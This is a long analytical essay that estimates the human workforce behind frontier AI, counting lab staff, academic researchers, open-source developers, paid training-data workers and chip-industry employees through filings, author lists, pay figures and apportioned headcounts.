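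Some research specialities are tiny. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a March 2026 column, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety at these companies might all fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred of the companies' many thousands of employees.

### Filings, profiles and author lists

Apart from asking someone who works there, researchers and journalists have three main ways to count a lab's people. Company filings are the most accurate for total staff, because they give a definite date and the company can count from its own payroll. But they seldom separate researchers from other employees, and they normally exclude contractors and the annotators who work for vendors. A filing can also cover only part of a lab, as OpenAI's British accounts do, or a much larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports headcount for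 the whole corporation, of which DeepMind is a small part.

Online profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, include job titles, but OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their employees "member of technical staff", a title that covers both the inventor of a training method and the engineer who maintains an internal tool. People also forget to update their profiles after leaving, and some never create one. I expect the errors to be largest in China, where LinkedIn closed its local service years ago.

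Third-party databases combine sources like these, and the results can look more precise than they are. Contrary Research gives Anthropic 1,097 employees "as of 2025", a 471% increase since 2022. That implies 192 employees in 2022, yet Pasricha reported 85 at the start of 2023. "As of 2025" is also vague for a company growing this fast. If headcount followed a smooth curve, Anthropic would have passed 1,097 employees in late February 2025 and reached about 2,500 by the end of December.

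Author lists are the only public record of who worked on a particular model, though they don't show how much each person did. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), on Google's open model, lists its authors alphabetically, so even the position of Demis Hassabis, who was running all of DeepMind, doesn't reflect his role. Author lists also leave out some people who helped. DeepSeek thanks Dolly Deng "and other testers" in an acknowledgment at the end of its V4 report, and annotators at outside vendors usually aren't mentioned.

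A cumulative count that adds up several labs' lists can also count the same person twice, because researchers change employers. About a quarter of the researchers who leave DeepMind now go to Anthropic, according to The Business Index's *Anthropic Is Now DeepMind's Top Talent Drain, Data Shows* (2026). Someone who worked on Gemini in 2025 and moved to Anthropic the next year would be both on Google's author list and among Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

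### Gemini's 3,000 contributors and DeepSeek's 200

Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has one of the longest author lists in the field. It names "over 3000 individuals across Google, including researchers, engineers, and operations staff", up from 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 about a year and a half earlier. The team surely grew in that time, but Google may also have started crediting a larger share of contributors.

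Three thousand people would be half of DeepMind, although "across Google" suggests that many of them worked elsewhere in the company. The headcount is also a poor measure of effort. If 500 of the 3,000 worked on the model full time for a year, 1,000 worked on it half time, and 1,500 helped for a month each, the first two groups would each have put in 500 person-years and the last group 125, for a total of 1,125. Google has not published the real breakdown, and with more people in the last group, the total effort could easily be half as large.

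The DeepSeek-V3 report of December 2024, by contrast, lists about 200 people, including annotators and business staff. That is close to the size of the entire company, if the source who spoke to Ifeng was right. Over half the company worked on algorithms, the role that most closely matches "researcher", which amounts to somewhat more than 100 people. Google's list is at least 15 times as long.

DeepSeek's results have not been weaker in proportion to its smaller workforce. According to AsiaOne, its V3 model and the successor, R1, drew wide praise in Silicon Valley and challenged American assumptions about what Chinese labs could do. In the V4 report, Xu and colleagues compare their model with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 report-writing tasks in Chinese. DeepSeek's model won 350, Google's won 162, and 15 were ties. DeepSeek ran this test itself, in its model's strongest language, so the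 result is weak evidence of overall ability. But if the number of contributors mattered most, a company with a fifteenth as many people would not be expected to win at all.

In mid-2025, when Google published the Gemini 2.5 report, Anthropic was competing directly with Google for the best model in the world. On the smooth curve, Anthropic would have had about 1,500 employees at that time, including sales staff and lawyers. So a lab could build a frontier model with fewer than 1,500 people, half the number Google credited.

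DeepSeek's example does not show that 200 people are enough to lead the field. DeepSeek could read what other labs had published and skip some of their failed experiments, and it offered fewer products than Google, whose Gemini models also handle images, audio and video. According to 凤凰网, DeepSeek also long underinvested in post-training, the later stage in which a lab turns a raw model into a useful assistant, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought this was a job for big companies.

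Liang now seems to have changed his mind, since DeepSeek is hiring for post-training. Cui Tianyi, who leads the team behind its agent software, said the company was adding 150 engineering posts because computing systems become much more complex as they grow, and its data, machines, training runs, tests and users were all increasing sharply. Moonshot's staff of 300 is, so far, evidence against the need to expand. I think a few hundred people can build a model close to the frontier, but staying at the frontier and serving many customers takes a few thousand.

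### Adding up the labs

A total for the eight labs requires some guesses, because several of the published figures are old. The table below gives low and high estimates of each lab's staff in autumn 2026.

| Lab | Low | High | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 5,300 | Filing |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | 8,000 | March figure; target for the end of the year |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 1,500 | 4,000 | 1,000 annotators plus a guess for everyone else |
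| Google DeepMind | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 either side of the 2025 estimates |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2,500 | 3,500 | 500 either side of the 2025 figure |
| DeepSeek | 200 | 500 | Lowest and highest estimates |
| Zhipu | 880 | 1,000 | Prospectus, rounded; estimate for 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 300 | 300 | Press report |
| **Total** | **20,180** | **29,600** | |

That gives roughly 20,000 to 30,000 people. Most of the uncertainty comes from OpenAI and SpaceX, which account for 6,000 of the 9,420-person difference between the two totals.

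To estimate research staff, meaning everyone who works directly on the models, it makes sense to split the labs into two groups. The first group, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit, employs many salespeople or annotators. The Anthropic calculation suggests that about 20% of staff at these labs are researchers, or 40% including the engineers who work on the models. The three labs have 11,300 staff on the low estimate and 17,300 on the high one, which gives a range of 2,260 research staff (20% of the low estimate) to 6,920 (40% of the high estimate).

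The other five labs probably have a higher share. The low figure of 50% is based on DeepSeek's "over half", and the high figure of 70% is a guess that leaves room for managers, product teams and operations staff. These labs together have an estimated 8,880 to 12,300 staff, which gives a range of 4,440 (50% of the low estimate) to 8,610 (70% of the high one).

Adding the two groups gives 2,260 + 4,440 = 6,700 at the low end and 6,920 + 8,610 = 15,530 at the high end, or about 7,000 to 16,000 people. Coelho's assumption of about 10,000 researchers is within this range. As a check, applying the same shares to DeepMind gives 2,500 to 4,900 direct contributors, a range that includes the just over 3,000 people Google credited on Gemini 2.5.

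Neither total includes the teams that train strong models within the much larger Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, or smaller developers such as Mistral in France. Including them would probably add a few thousand people to the staff total and fewer to the research total.

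## Academics, open-source developers and paid writers of training data

The labs' 7,000 to 16,000 direct contributors rely on many people outside the companies. University researchers publish methods that labs adopt, open-source developers maintain software that labs run, and freelancers write and grade examples for models to learn from. The freelancers probably put in the most hours, the equivalent of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 full-time jobs. There are many more academics, perhaps a million, but labs use only a small part of their research in frontier models.

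### How many people do AI research

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the broadest recent count. Its figures come from the company Zeki Data, which identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, datasets and models. For 2025 it found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The total for the 21 countries listed is about 523,000, which is close to CSET's figure for American AI developers only by coincidence.

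China is not on the list. It published about 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States in 2024. If it had the same number of authors per paper, it would have about 540,000 authors and inventors, and the total would be just over a million. This estimate is very rough because 39% of that year's papers had no known country.

Most of these people do work that is only distantly related to frontier AI. Zeki's specialisations include healthcare and bioinformatics, for example, and someone who trains a small model to read scans counts the same as someone who studies how to train language models. The figures also include company researchers, so some of the 523,000 are already in the labs' headcounts.

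Paper counts help narrow this down. Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Universities produced 68% of those with a known affiliation and industry 11.5%. Only about 34,000 of the 258,000, or 13%, dealt with generative AI, the branch that includes chatbots and image generators. Such counts have gaps. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that its figures miss research published only in languages other than English, and that many Chinese journals are absent from the underlying sources. It also counts a paper once for each country its authors work in, so adding up national totals overstates the number of papers.

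Conferences give a better idea of how many people work on the core methods. The largest that Stanford HAI tracks is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Submissions to its main track grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The conference accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions and needed 21,921 technical reviewers, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2025). About 26,000 people attended, in person or online. Attendance at all 16 conferences in Stanford HAI's data came to 101,000, but many researchers go to more than one.

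### From author lists to working time

If the average NeurIPS paper has six authors, the 5,290 accepted papers have 31,740 author credits. The number of people is lower, because many authors appear on more than one paper. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists the name Li Shen on 25 papers and Dacheng Tao on 24. Li Shen is a common name, so the database might have merged several people into one. If all 25 papers belong to one person, that researcher had about two weeks for each, so they probably supervised or advised on most of them. Databases can also count one person twice if they publish under two spellings of their name.

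If the average author appears on 1.5 accepted papers, there were about 21,000 authors. This estimate leaves out everyone whose only submission was among the three-quarters that NeurIPS rejected.

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the teams behind AI papers have grown over three decades, but these papers' author lists are as poor a guide to effort as those of the labs. Academics also have other duties. If a professor spends a quarter of the week on AI research and four doctoral students each spend three-quarters of theirs, the five of them make up only 3.25 full-time equivalents.

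### Two university results that reached the labs

Labs seldom disclose which papers they use, but some cases are easy to trace. In 2022 Tri Dao and four colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, published FlashAttention, a faster way to run the part of a transformer that compares each token with the others. Earlier programs wrote the full table of comparisons to a GPU's main memory and read it back, which wasted a lot of time. FlashAttention processes the table in blocks that fit in the chip's much faster internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding. OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025, that FlashAttention saved memory and sped up training.

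Six Stanford researchers published direct preference optimisation, or DPO, in 2023. At the time, labs usually taught a model to give answers people preferred by training a second model to predict those preferences, then using reinforcement learning to make the first model's answers score well with the second. DPO removes the second model. It uses pairs of answers to the same question and adjusts the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, which was among the strongest open models of 2024.

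The two papers list 11 authors in total, but Stefano Ermon is on both, so only ten people wrote them. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, later joined OpenAI, so a cumulative count could include him twice, as an academic and as lab staff.

The share of outside research that the labs use is much harder to estimate. One approach is to start with the 258,000 papers of 2024 and subtract industry's 11.5%, which leaves about 228,000. If each paper took half a person-year, or six people working for a month each, together they took about 114,000 person-years. If the labs use 1% to 5% of these papers (all the papers accepted at NeurIPS would be about 2.3%), outside researchers contributed 1,100 to 5,700 person-years in 2024.

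This is arguably too strict, because a lab's headcount includes researchers whose experiments failed. Counting academics the same way would include everyone outside industry who works on generative AI, whether or not a lab uses their results. Their roughly 30,000 papers represent about 15,000 person-years, slightly below the high estimate of 16,000 direct contributors at the labs.

The academics' share could also be changing. Stanford HAI found that industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024. The drop may only mean that companies are publishing less of their best work, which would also make it harder to tell which outside ideas they build on.

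### Who maintains PyTorch, Triton and vLLM

OpenAI's gpt-oss card also names PyTorch and Triton. Triton, a language for writing fast GPU programs, began as Philippe Tillet's doctoral research at Harvard, and OpenAI took over its development after he joined the company. A third widely used project, vLLM, which runs finished models for users, started at the University of California, Berkeley. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it had built its own serving software from an early copy of vLLM.

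PyTorch's release notes give the number of contributors to each version. Version 2.8, released in August 2025, contained 4,164 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) from 585 people, made in the roughly 15 weeks since the previous version. According to its release notes, vLLM 0.11, released two months later, contained 538 commits from 207 people, 65 of them first-time contributors. Triton is smaller, with a few hundred contributors in total.

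The average PyTorch contributor made seven commits and the average vLLM contributor fewer than three, but a few people usually do most of the work. In a 2002 study of the Apache web server, Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb found that nearly 400 people had contributed code and the top 15 had made more than 80% of the changes. PyTorch is far larger and has many more full-time developers, so its top 15 have probably made a smaller share of the changes. But it probably also has a core group who work on it every day and many others who fix one bug.

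Large companies pay most of the core group. Meta created PyTorch and has employed most of its lead maintainers, even after it handed the project to an independent foundation in 2022. Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle found that Meta's contributions fell after the handover while those of outside companies rose, mainly because chipmakers contributed more. AMD, Intel and Nvidia have an interest in making these libraries run well on their chips. An OpenAI engineer who works on Triton is already in the lab's headcount, and an Nvidia engineer who does so would be in any count of the chip industry's workforce. The number of unpaid volunteers who do substantial work on these three libraries is probably quite small.

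PyTorch does not publish how much time its contributors spend, so converting the 585 people into full-time equivalents takes some assumptions:

| Type of contributor | People | Assumed time over the 15 weeks | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 100 | Full time | 100 |
| Regular | 150 | A quarter of their time | 37.5 |
| Occasional | 335 | One week each | 22.3 |
| **Total** | **585** | | **about 160** |

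The estimate depends most on the size of the core group. With 50 core and 200 regular contributors, the total would be equivalent to about 122 full-time developers. As a rough check, PyTorch received about 278 commits a week, so if a full-time developer makes one to three a week, the project had the equivalent of 93 to 278 full-time developers. Counting commits is getting less reliable, because a developer using an AI coding tool may spend only a few minutes on a commit. Neither method includes people who reviewed code, answered questions or wrote bug reports without committing anything.

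Frontier labs depend on dozens of other libraries, most of them smaller than PyTorch. If 20 of them averaged 50 full-time equivalents each, they would add 1,000. A reasonable guess for all the open-source software close to frontier training and serving is therefore 500 to 2,000 full-time equivalents. Many other organisations use the same code, so only part of this work should be credited to frontier AI. A share of 20% to 50% would be 100 to 1,000.

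Some much larger numbers for open-source AI measure interest more than work. GitHub users had given AI projects about 70 million stars by 2025, according to Stanford HAI, but a star is a bookmark that takes one click to add. Uploads of models to the sharing platform Hugging Face more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, but many are lightly modified copies of models that companies released, and hardly any will affect a frontier lab's training.

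### Registered and active data workers

Companies that sell training data advertise very large workforces. Mercor recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI labs. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that more than five million experts in its network are "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But only about 30,000 people, or 0.6% of the network, work on its platform in a given week, according to company figures reported in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

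The payments also point to the lower figure. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) put them at more than $4 million a day in August 2026, which is about $133 each for 30,000 contractors but only 80 cents each for five million. Most of the network must be people who signed up or did a project in the past and are not working now.

| Supplier | Advertised or reported workforce | Active workers |
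|---|---|---|
| Mercor | More than 5 million in its network | About 30,000 a week |
| Turing | More than 4 million in its talent pool (2025) | No public figure |
| Surge AI | A million hired | No public figure |
| Scale AI | More than 700,000 graduates | No public figure |

The Surge figure comes from *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (Fortson, 2025). It is the number of people the company has hired, so it may include many who have stopped working for it. Turing's pool started as a way to match software engineers with employers, and many of them may never have worked on training data. The four figures add up to nearly 11 million, but the same person can register with every company.

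The best attempt to avoid counting people twice covers only the United States. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimated that nearly 200,000 people earned money from annotation there in 2024, after adjusting for those on several platforms, and that annotation companies supported another 9,000 full-time jobs. Scale AI commissioned the study, as its *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) acknowledges, and the estimate relies partly on Scale's data. It also includes people who label street scenes for self-driving cars or mark tumours on medical scans, which is usually unrelated to frontier models.

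### How many hours they work

Oxford Economics also surveyed 914 Americans on Outlier, Scale's platform for freelance annotators. 30% said they usually spent less than ten hours a week on the work, and only 9% said 40 or more. Using the midpoint of each range of hours gives an average of about 19.5 hours, roughly half a full-time job. Most respondents also had other commitments, including 23% who had a full-time job and 12% who had a part-time one.

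Many of the 200,000 people probably worked for only part of 2024. If all of them had worked 19.5 hours every week, they would have put in about 203 million hours. Oxford Economics puts the industry's American revenue at $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, and if two-thirds went to the workers, they would have earned only $9 to $16 an hour. That is implausibly low for a group in which 84% of those surveyed had a degree. At $30 an hour, that two-thirds share would pay for 30,000 to 56,000 full-time workers.

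Average pay at Mercor was above $85 an hour in late 2025, according to Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*. At $85, the company's $4 million a day buys about 47,000 hours, or 17 million a year. That equals roughly 8,600 people working 2,000 hours each. If average pay has since fallen to $60, the equivalent is about 12,200 people. A fall is possible, since contractors told 凤凰网's reporter that rates tended to drop as projects went on.

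Mercor's accounts fit this reasonably well. Its revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026, and the company pays about two-thirds of that to contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly earned 4.16 billion yuan in the first half, more than in all of last year"). That is about $3.7 million a day in contractor pay; The Star reported $4 million shortly afterwards.

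The headcount of 30,000 is less convincing. In late 2025, when Mercor was paying its contractors $1.5 million a day, Fast Company Middle East gave the same figure for people signed to the platform. Daily payments have since grown to more than two and a half times that amount, so either the average contractor works much more or the 30,000 is out of date. An estimate based on payments avoids this problem, because the total hours are the same however many people share them.

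Even recorded hours can be wrong. Mercor's contractors run software that tracks their time to the second, but a screenwriter whom 凤凰网 calls Chris switched it off while reading instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over, because he was afraid of being removed from the project. Those hours are missing from the total. Another contractor, whose time allowance had shrunk from eight hours a task to three and a half, secretly used chatbots to write problems that chatbots could not solve, so some of the supposedly human work came from AI.

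Surge had more than $1 billion in annual revenue in late 2025. If it also pays two-thirds of that to its workers, at a guessed average of $20 to $60 an hour, it employs the equivalent of 5,600 to 16,700 people full-time. Adding Mercor brings the total to about 14,000 to 29,000. Scale, Turing and smaller companies such as Invisible Technologies and Micro1 might double that to roughly 30,000 to 60,000, though this is also a guess.

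By these figures, Mercor's contractors work about 11 hours a week and Outlier's about 19.5. At those hours, the 30,000 to 60,000 full-time equivalents would be roughly 60,000 to 220,000 people in a typical week, and more over a year, because projects start and stop. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) describes a writer, Katya, whose first project was suspended two days after she started and then cancelled. Her second began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract.

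Most of this work is for AI developers, for now. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. These include OpenAI, Anthropic and newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor reportedly expects these companies' share of its revenue to be less than a third by 2030. If so, its payroll could keep growing while the part that belongs in a count of the frontier workforce shrinks.

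### Research effort or raw material

Deciding whether to count data workers as part of the research workforce is harder than estimating how many there are. Economists usually treat data as a material. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), for instance, calls data one of three inputs to AI production, alongside computing power and algorithms. On this view, a lab buys training examples much as it buys chips, and the people who write the examples are suppliers, not AI researchers.

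Labs that buy data from Invisible sometimes expect it to find 50 experts in a field like computational biology overnight and deliver usable data within a week, the company's chief executive, Matt Fitzpatrick, told Fast Company Middle East. Some labs order from several suppliers and compare the results. The workers often don't know which company they are helping. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person spoke. He guessed that he was helping a chatbot talk more naturally, but nobody had told him.

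Other tasks are much closer to research. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* describes the work that follows when a lab finds a weakness in a model. Someone turns the weakness into a task and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Others judge whether an answer is correct or merely fluent, and settle disputed cases. In fields without an automatic test of success, the rubric largely determines what the model learns to do. A lab employee who wrote the rubric would count as a direct contributor, so it seems inconsistent to leave out a freelancer who does the same job.

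Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works for Mercor, gives models medical questions that might have stumped her in practice, looks for where they fail, and then writes an ideal response. Finding the failures resembles the work of a lab's own testers, while writing the ideal response depends mainly on her medical knowledge.

Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, describes the company as "a lot closer to a research lab" than a typical start-up. He has an obvious interest in saying so, since research sells for more than labelling. But some of these experts may now count as research personnel under the OECD's rule on agency workers, which depends on whether the research unit chooses the individuals. A Mercor product manager said the company sometimes looks for named people because so few meet the client's requirements.

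A sensible compromise is to count people who design tasks, rubrics and tests as part of the research effort, and to treat recordings, transcripts and routine ratings as materials that researchers use. This division also suits a comparison with automated researchers, because an AI system that could do all of AI research would have to find models' weaknesses and devise tasks to fix them, but could still pay a doctor for medical knowledge, as human researchers do.

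Nobody publishes how the hours divide between design and other work. In an Oxford Economics survey, only 3% of Outlier users said they contributed most to rubric projects, but Mercor's contractors seem to spend far more of their time on rubrics and on problems meant to make a model fail. If between a tenth and a half of all the hours go into design, that work amounts to 3,000 to 30,000 full-time equivalents.

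### Ranges for the three groups

| Group | People involved | Full-time equivalents for frontier AI | Largest source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside researchers | 500,000 to 1 million in AI generally | 1,000 to 15,000 | Whether to count research that labs never use |
| Open-source developers | Perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 a year | 100 to 1,000 | Time per contributor and the labs' share of use |
| Data workers, all tasks | 60,000 to 220,000 in a typical week | 30,000 to 60,000 | Pay and hours outside Mercor |
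| Data workers, design only | Unknown | 3,000 to 30,000 | Share of hours spent on design |

The bottom row is part of the one above it, so a total should include only one of them. Adding the other rows to the labs' staff can also count some people twice. A doctoral student who spends the summer at Google DeepMind may appear on a university paper and in Google's credits in the same year. Whether Meta's PyTorch engineers are in the headcount of its Superintelligence Labs depends on where the company places their team. The annotators at SpaceX's AI unit are data workers, but they are on a lab's payroll and already in its total.

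One person can fall into several categories. Mark Esposito, a Harvard professor of economics and public policy, began working with Micro1 by training AI to answer policy questions and is now its chief economist. He could be counted as an academic, a data worker or a member of a supplier's staff, or as all three. Using full-time equivalents reduces this multiple counting, but only if each estimate includes just the hours he spends in that role.

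## Engineers and workers in the chip supply chain

Among the companies behind frontier AI, those that design, make and install its hardware employ the most people. The main chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers employ about half a million, but most of their work goes into phones, cars and other products, or into AI systems outside the frontier labs. Counting workers in proportion to the share of output that frontier labs use gives about 53,000 people, of whom about 22,000 work in research and development.

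### Chip design

Nvidia, the biggest supplier of AI chips, had about 42,000 employees in January 2026. About 31,000 of them worked in research and development, and the other 11,000 in sales, operations and administration. The research and development staff are a broader group than the AI chip designers in Shulman's tally, because they include people who design gaming chips and people who write CUDA, the software that lets programmers run general calculations on Nvidia's processors.

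Nvidia's closest rival, AMD, reported about 31,000 employees in December 2025 but did not say how many were researchers. If the share is the same as at Nvidia (74%), AMD has about 23,000. Broadcom's annual report, *Form 10-K*, puts its workforce at about 33,000 in November 2025, with 57% (about 18,800) in research and development. Many of these employees sell or develop business software that has little to do with AI, because Broadcom bought the software company VMware in 2023.

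Google designs AI chips called TPUs with help from Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. Neither company publishes the size of its chip teams, so the totals below leave them out. The teams probably have a few thousand engineers in total, which is small compared with Nvidia's workforce but not with a frontier lab's.

In *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain*, the anthropologist Joseph Wilson describes his fieldwork between 2023 and 2025 at a much smaller company, a Toronto start-up that designs AI chips, which he calls NextChipAI. Its engineers prepared thousands of digital blueprints and sent them to TSMC in Taiwan. Three or four months later, a courier delivered 36 prototypes, each the size of a Post-it note. Four failed the first electrical tests, and the engineers spent several more weeks testing the rest before the company shipped any to customers.

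About 200 people worked in the Toronto office. Zaid, one of the hardware engineers, guessed that 30,000 or 40,000 people had taken part in making the chip, including outside vendors, or at least 150 elsewhere for each person in the office. As with Read's count of pencil makers, there is no natural place to stop counting. TSMC alone employs more than twice as many people as Zaid's higher figure, but only a small fraction of them could have worked on his chip.

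### Fabrication, equipment and memory

TSMC had 90,557 employees at the end of 2025, about 20,000 more than Shulman's figure for 2023. The largest group was the 44,690 "professionals", a category that would include most engineers. Only 24,917 employees, just over a quarter, were technicians, partly because robots carry the silicon wafers around the factory. Half of all employees had a master's degree. The total excludes contractors, such as the more than 1,800 security staff whom TSMC hires from outside companies.

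TSMC spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, but its workforce statistics don't separate researchers from other professionals. The company opened a research centre in Hsinchu in 2023 with room for more than 7,000 people, so 8,000 researchers is a reasonable guess. The number could be much higher, because engineers at individual factories also improve the manufacturing process, and it is unclear how many of them count as researchers.

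ASML's *Strategic report* gives a workforce of more than 44,000 full-time equivalents for 2025, so the headcount is probably a little higher. That total excludes the staff of its 5,100 suppliers. The company spent €4.7 billion on research and development. If each researcher cost about €300,000 a year, including materials and outside help, that would pay for nearly 16,000 people; this report uses 15,000 below. In early 2026, despite record sales, ASML planned to cut about 1,700 positions from its technology and IT departments, mostly in the Netherlands (Evertiq, *ASML plans 1,700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook*, 2026). That is about 4% of its staff.

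Besides lithography, making a chip requires machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch them away and inspect the result. The four largest makers of these machines are Applied Materials (about 36,000 employees in 2025), Tokyo Electron and Lam Research (nearly 20,000 each) and KLA (about 15,000). Together they employ about 90,000 people. If a quarter of them work in research and development, that is about 22,500 people.

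AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Only three companies make it in large volumes. SK Hynix had about 34,000 employees in South Korea in mid-2025, Samsung's chip division had about 78,000 there, and Micron had about 53,000 worldwide. Together they had about 165,000 employees, not counting the Korean companies' factories abroad. A fifth of them, or 33,000, might be researchers, but this is a guess.

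### Who uses the world's AI chips

To work out what share of these people to credit to frontier AI, one first needs to know how many of the world's AI chips the frontier labs use. Epoch AI estimates this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the five labs with the most computing power, as of December 2025:

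| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceX's AI unit | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five labs add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but customers had not installed all of them. The five labs used 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running if installation takes three months, or 51% of roughly 12 million if it takes six.

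The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. The estimate for DeepMind is much less certain, because although Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, about half of that went to its cloud business, and DeepMind shared the rest with other parts of the company. Meta also uses large numbers of AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see on Instagram and Facebook. Other chips serve smaller AI developers, run open models, or support research in fields such as biology and robotics.

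A share of 40% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 30% to 50%. It leaves out DeepSeek and other developers beyond the top five. It also leaves out the chips that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips might add as much as five percentage points.

The 40% is a share of all the chips in use, but the people at TSMC and Nvidia spent 2025 making new ones. The labs' share of new chips could be higher if the labs are growing faster than the rest of the market. On Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If the 16 million running worldwide at the end of the year were three times as many as a year earlier, the world added about 10.7 million. OpenAI would then have taken 13% of the new capacity, compared with 11% of the total, which is a fairly small difference.

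Chip performance is also an imperfect measure of labour. A new chip may count as several H100s, but it doesn't take several times as many technicians to make. Labs that buy the newest chips therefore use a larger share of the world's computing power than of the factory work that goes into making chips.

### Crediting half a million people in part

The calculation multiplies a company's staff by the share of its output that goes into AI chips, then multiplies the result by the frontier labs' 40% share.

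NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026) reports that data centre products brought in $194 billion of the company's $216 billion in revenue in the year to January 2026, or 90%. Nearly all of those products are for AI, which gives an estimate of 42,000 × 0.9 = 37,800 people who worked on AI chips or in support of them. Of these, 37,800 × 0.4 = 15,120 count towards frontier AI. The same calculation for the 31,000 researchers gives 11,160.

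Estimates for the other companies require more guesswork. TSMC's management told investors that AI processors accounted for a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. That is consistent with its sales figures, in which the largest customer, unnamed but probably Nvidia, accounted for 19% of revenue, up from 12% the year before. Rounding the AI share up to 20%, to allow for the networking chips and other parts in an AI server, gives 90,557 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 7,200 people.

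In its 2025 financial year, Broadcom earned about $20 billion of its $64 billion in revenue, or roughly 30%, from AI. AMD doesn't report revenue from its AI processors separately, but they probably brought in about a fifth of its total.

*Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* gives ASML's 2025 sales for logic chips (€16.1 billion), memory (€8.4 billion) and service and upgrades (€8.2 billion), but does not separate AI from other uses. Separating them may be getting harder. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the company at first expected AI to increase demand from only some of its customers, but that by the end of 2025 most of them were adding capacity because of it. The table uses 20% for all the equipment makers, assuming that AI chips make up about the same share of their machines' output as of TSMC's. It also uses 20% for memory. Micron earned about 27% of its 2025 revenue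 from high-bandwidth memory and other specialised server memory, but these products sell for much more than ordinary memory, so their share of the work is probably smaller.

| Company or group | All staff | AI share | Staff credited to frontier AI | Research staff | Research staff credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 42,000 | 90% | 15,100 | 31,000 | 11,200 |
| AMD | 31,000 | 20% | 2,500 | 23,000* | 1,800 |
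| Broadcom | 33,000 | 30% | 4,000 | 18,800 | 2,300 |
| TSMC | 90,600 | 20% | 7,200 | 8,000* | 600 |
| ASML | 44,000 | 20% | 3,500 | 15,000* | 1,200 |
| Four other equipment makers | 90,000 | 20% | 7,200 | 22,500* | 1,800 |
| Three memory makers | 165,000 | 20% | 13,200 | 33,000* | 2,600 |
| **Total** | **495,600** | | **52,700** | **151,300** | **21,500** |

\* Estimated, because the figures used here do not include a research headcount.

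Nvidia has less than a tenth of all the staff but more than a quarter of the people credited to frontier AI, and about half of the credited researchers. The memory makers have a third of the staff but only an eighth of the credited researchers. The total is therefore most sensitive to the figures for Nvidia, which are also the most reliable.

A frontier share of 30% would lower the estimate of 52,700 to about 40,000, and a share of 50% would raise it to 66,000. Both numbers exceed the labs' own 20,000 to 30,000 employees, but by much less than the raw headcounts do. In Shulman's tally, Nvidia and TSMC had more than 40 times as many people as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. By current figures they have seven to nine times as many, because the labs have grown much faster. When only the share of their staff apportioned to frontier AI is counted, the two chip companies have 22,300 people, slightly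 more than the 15,000 to 20,000 at the three labs.

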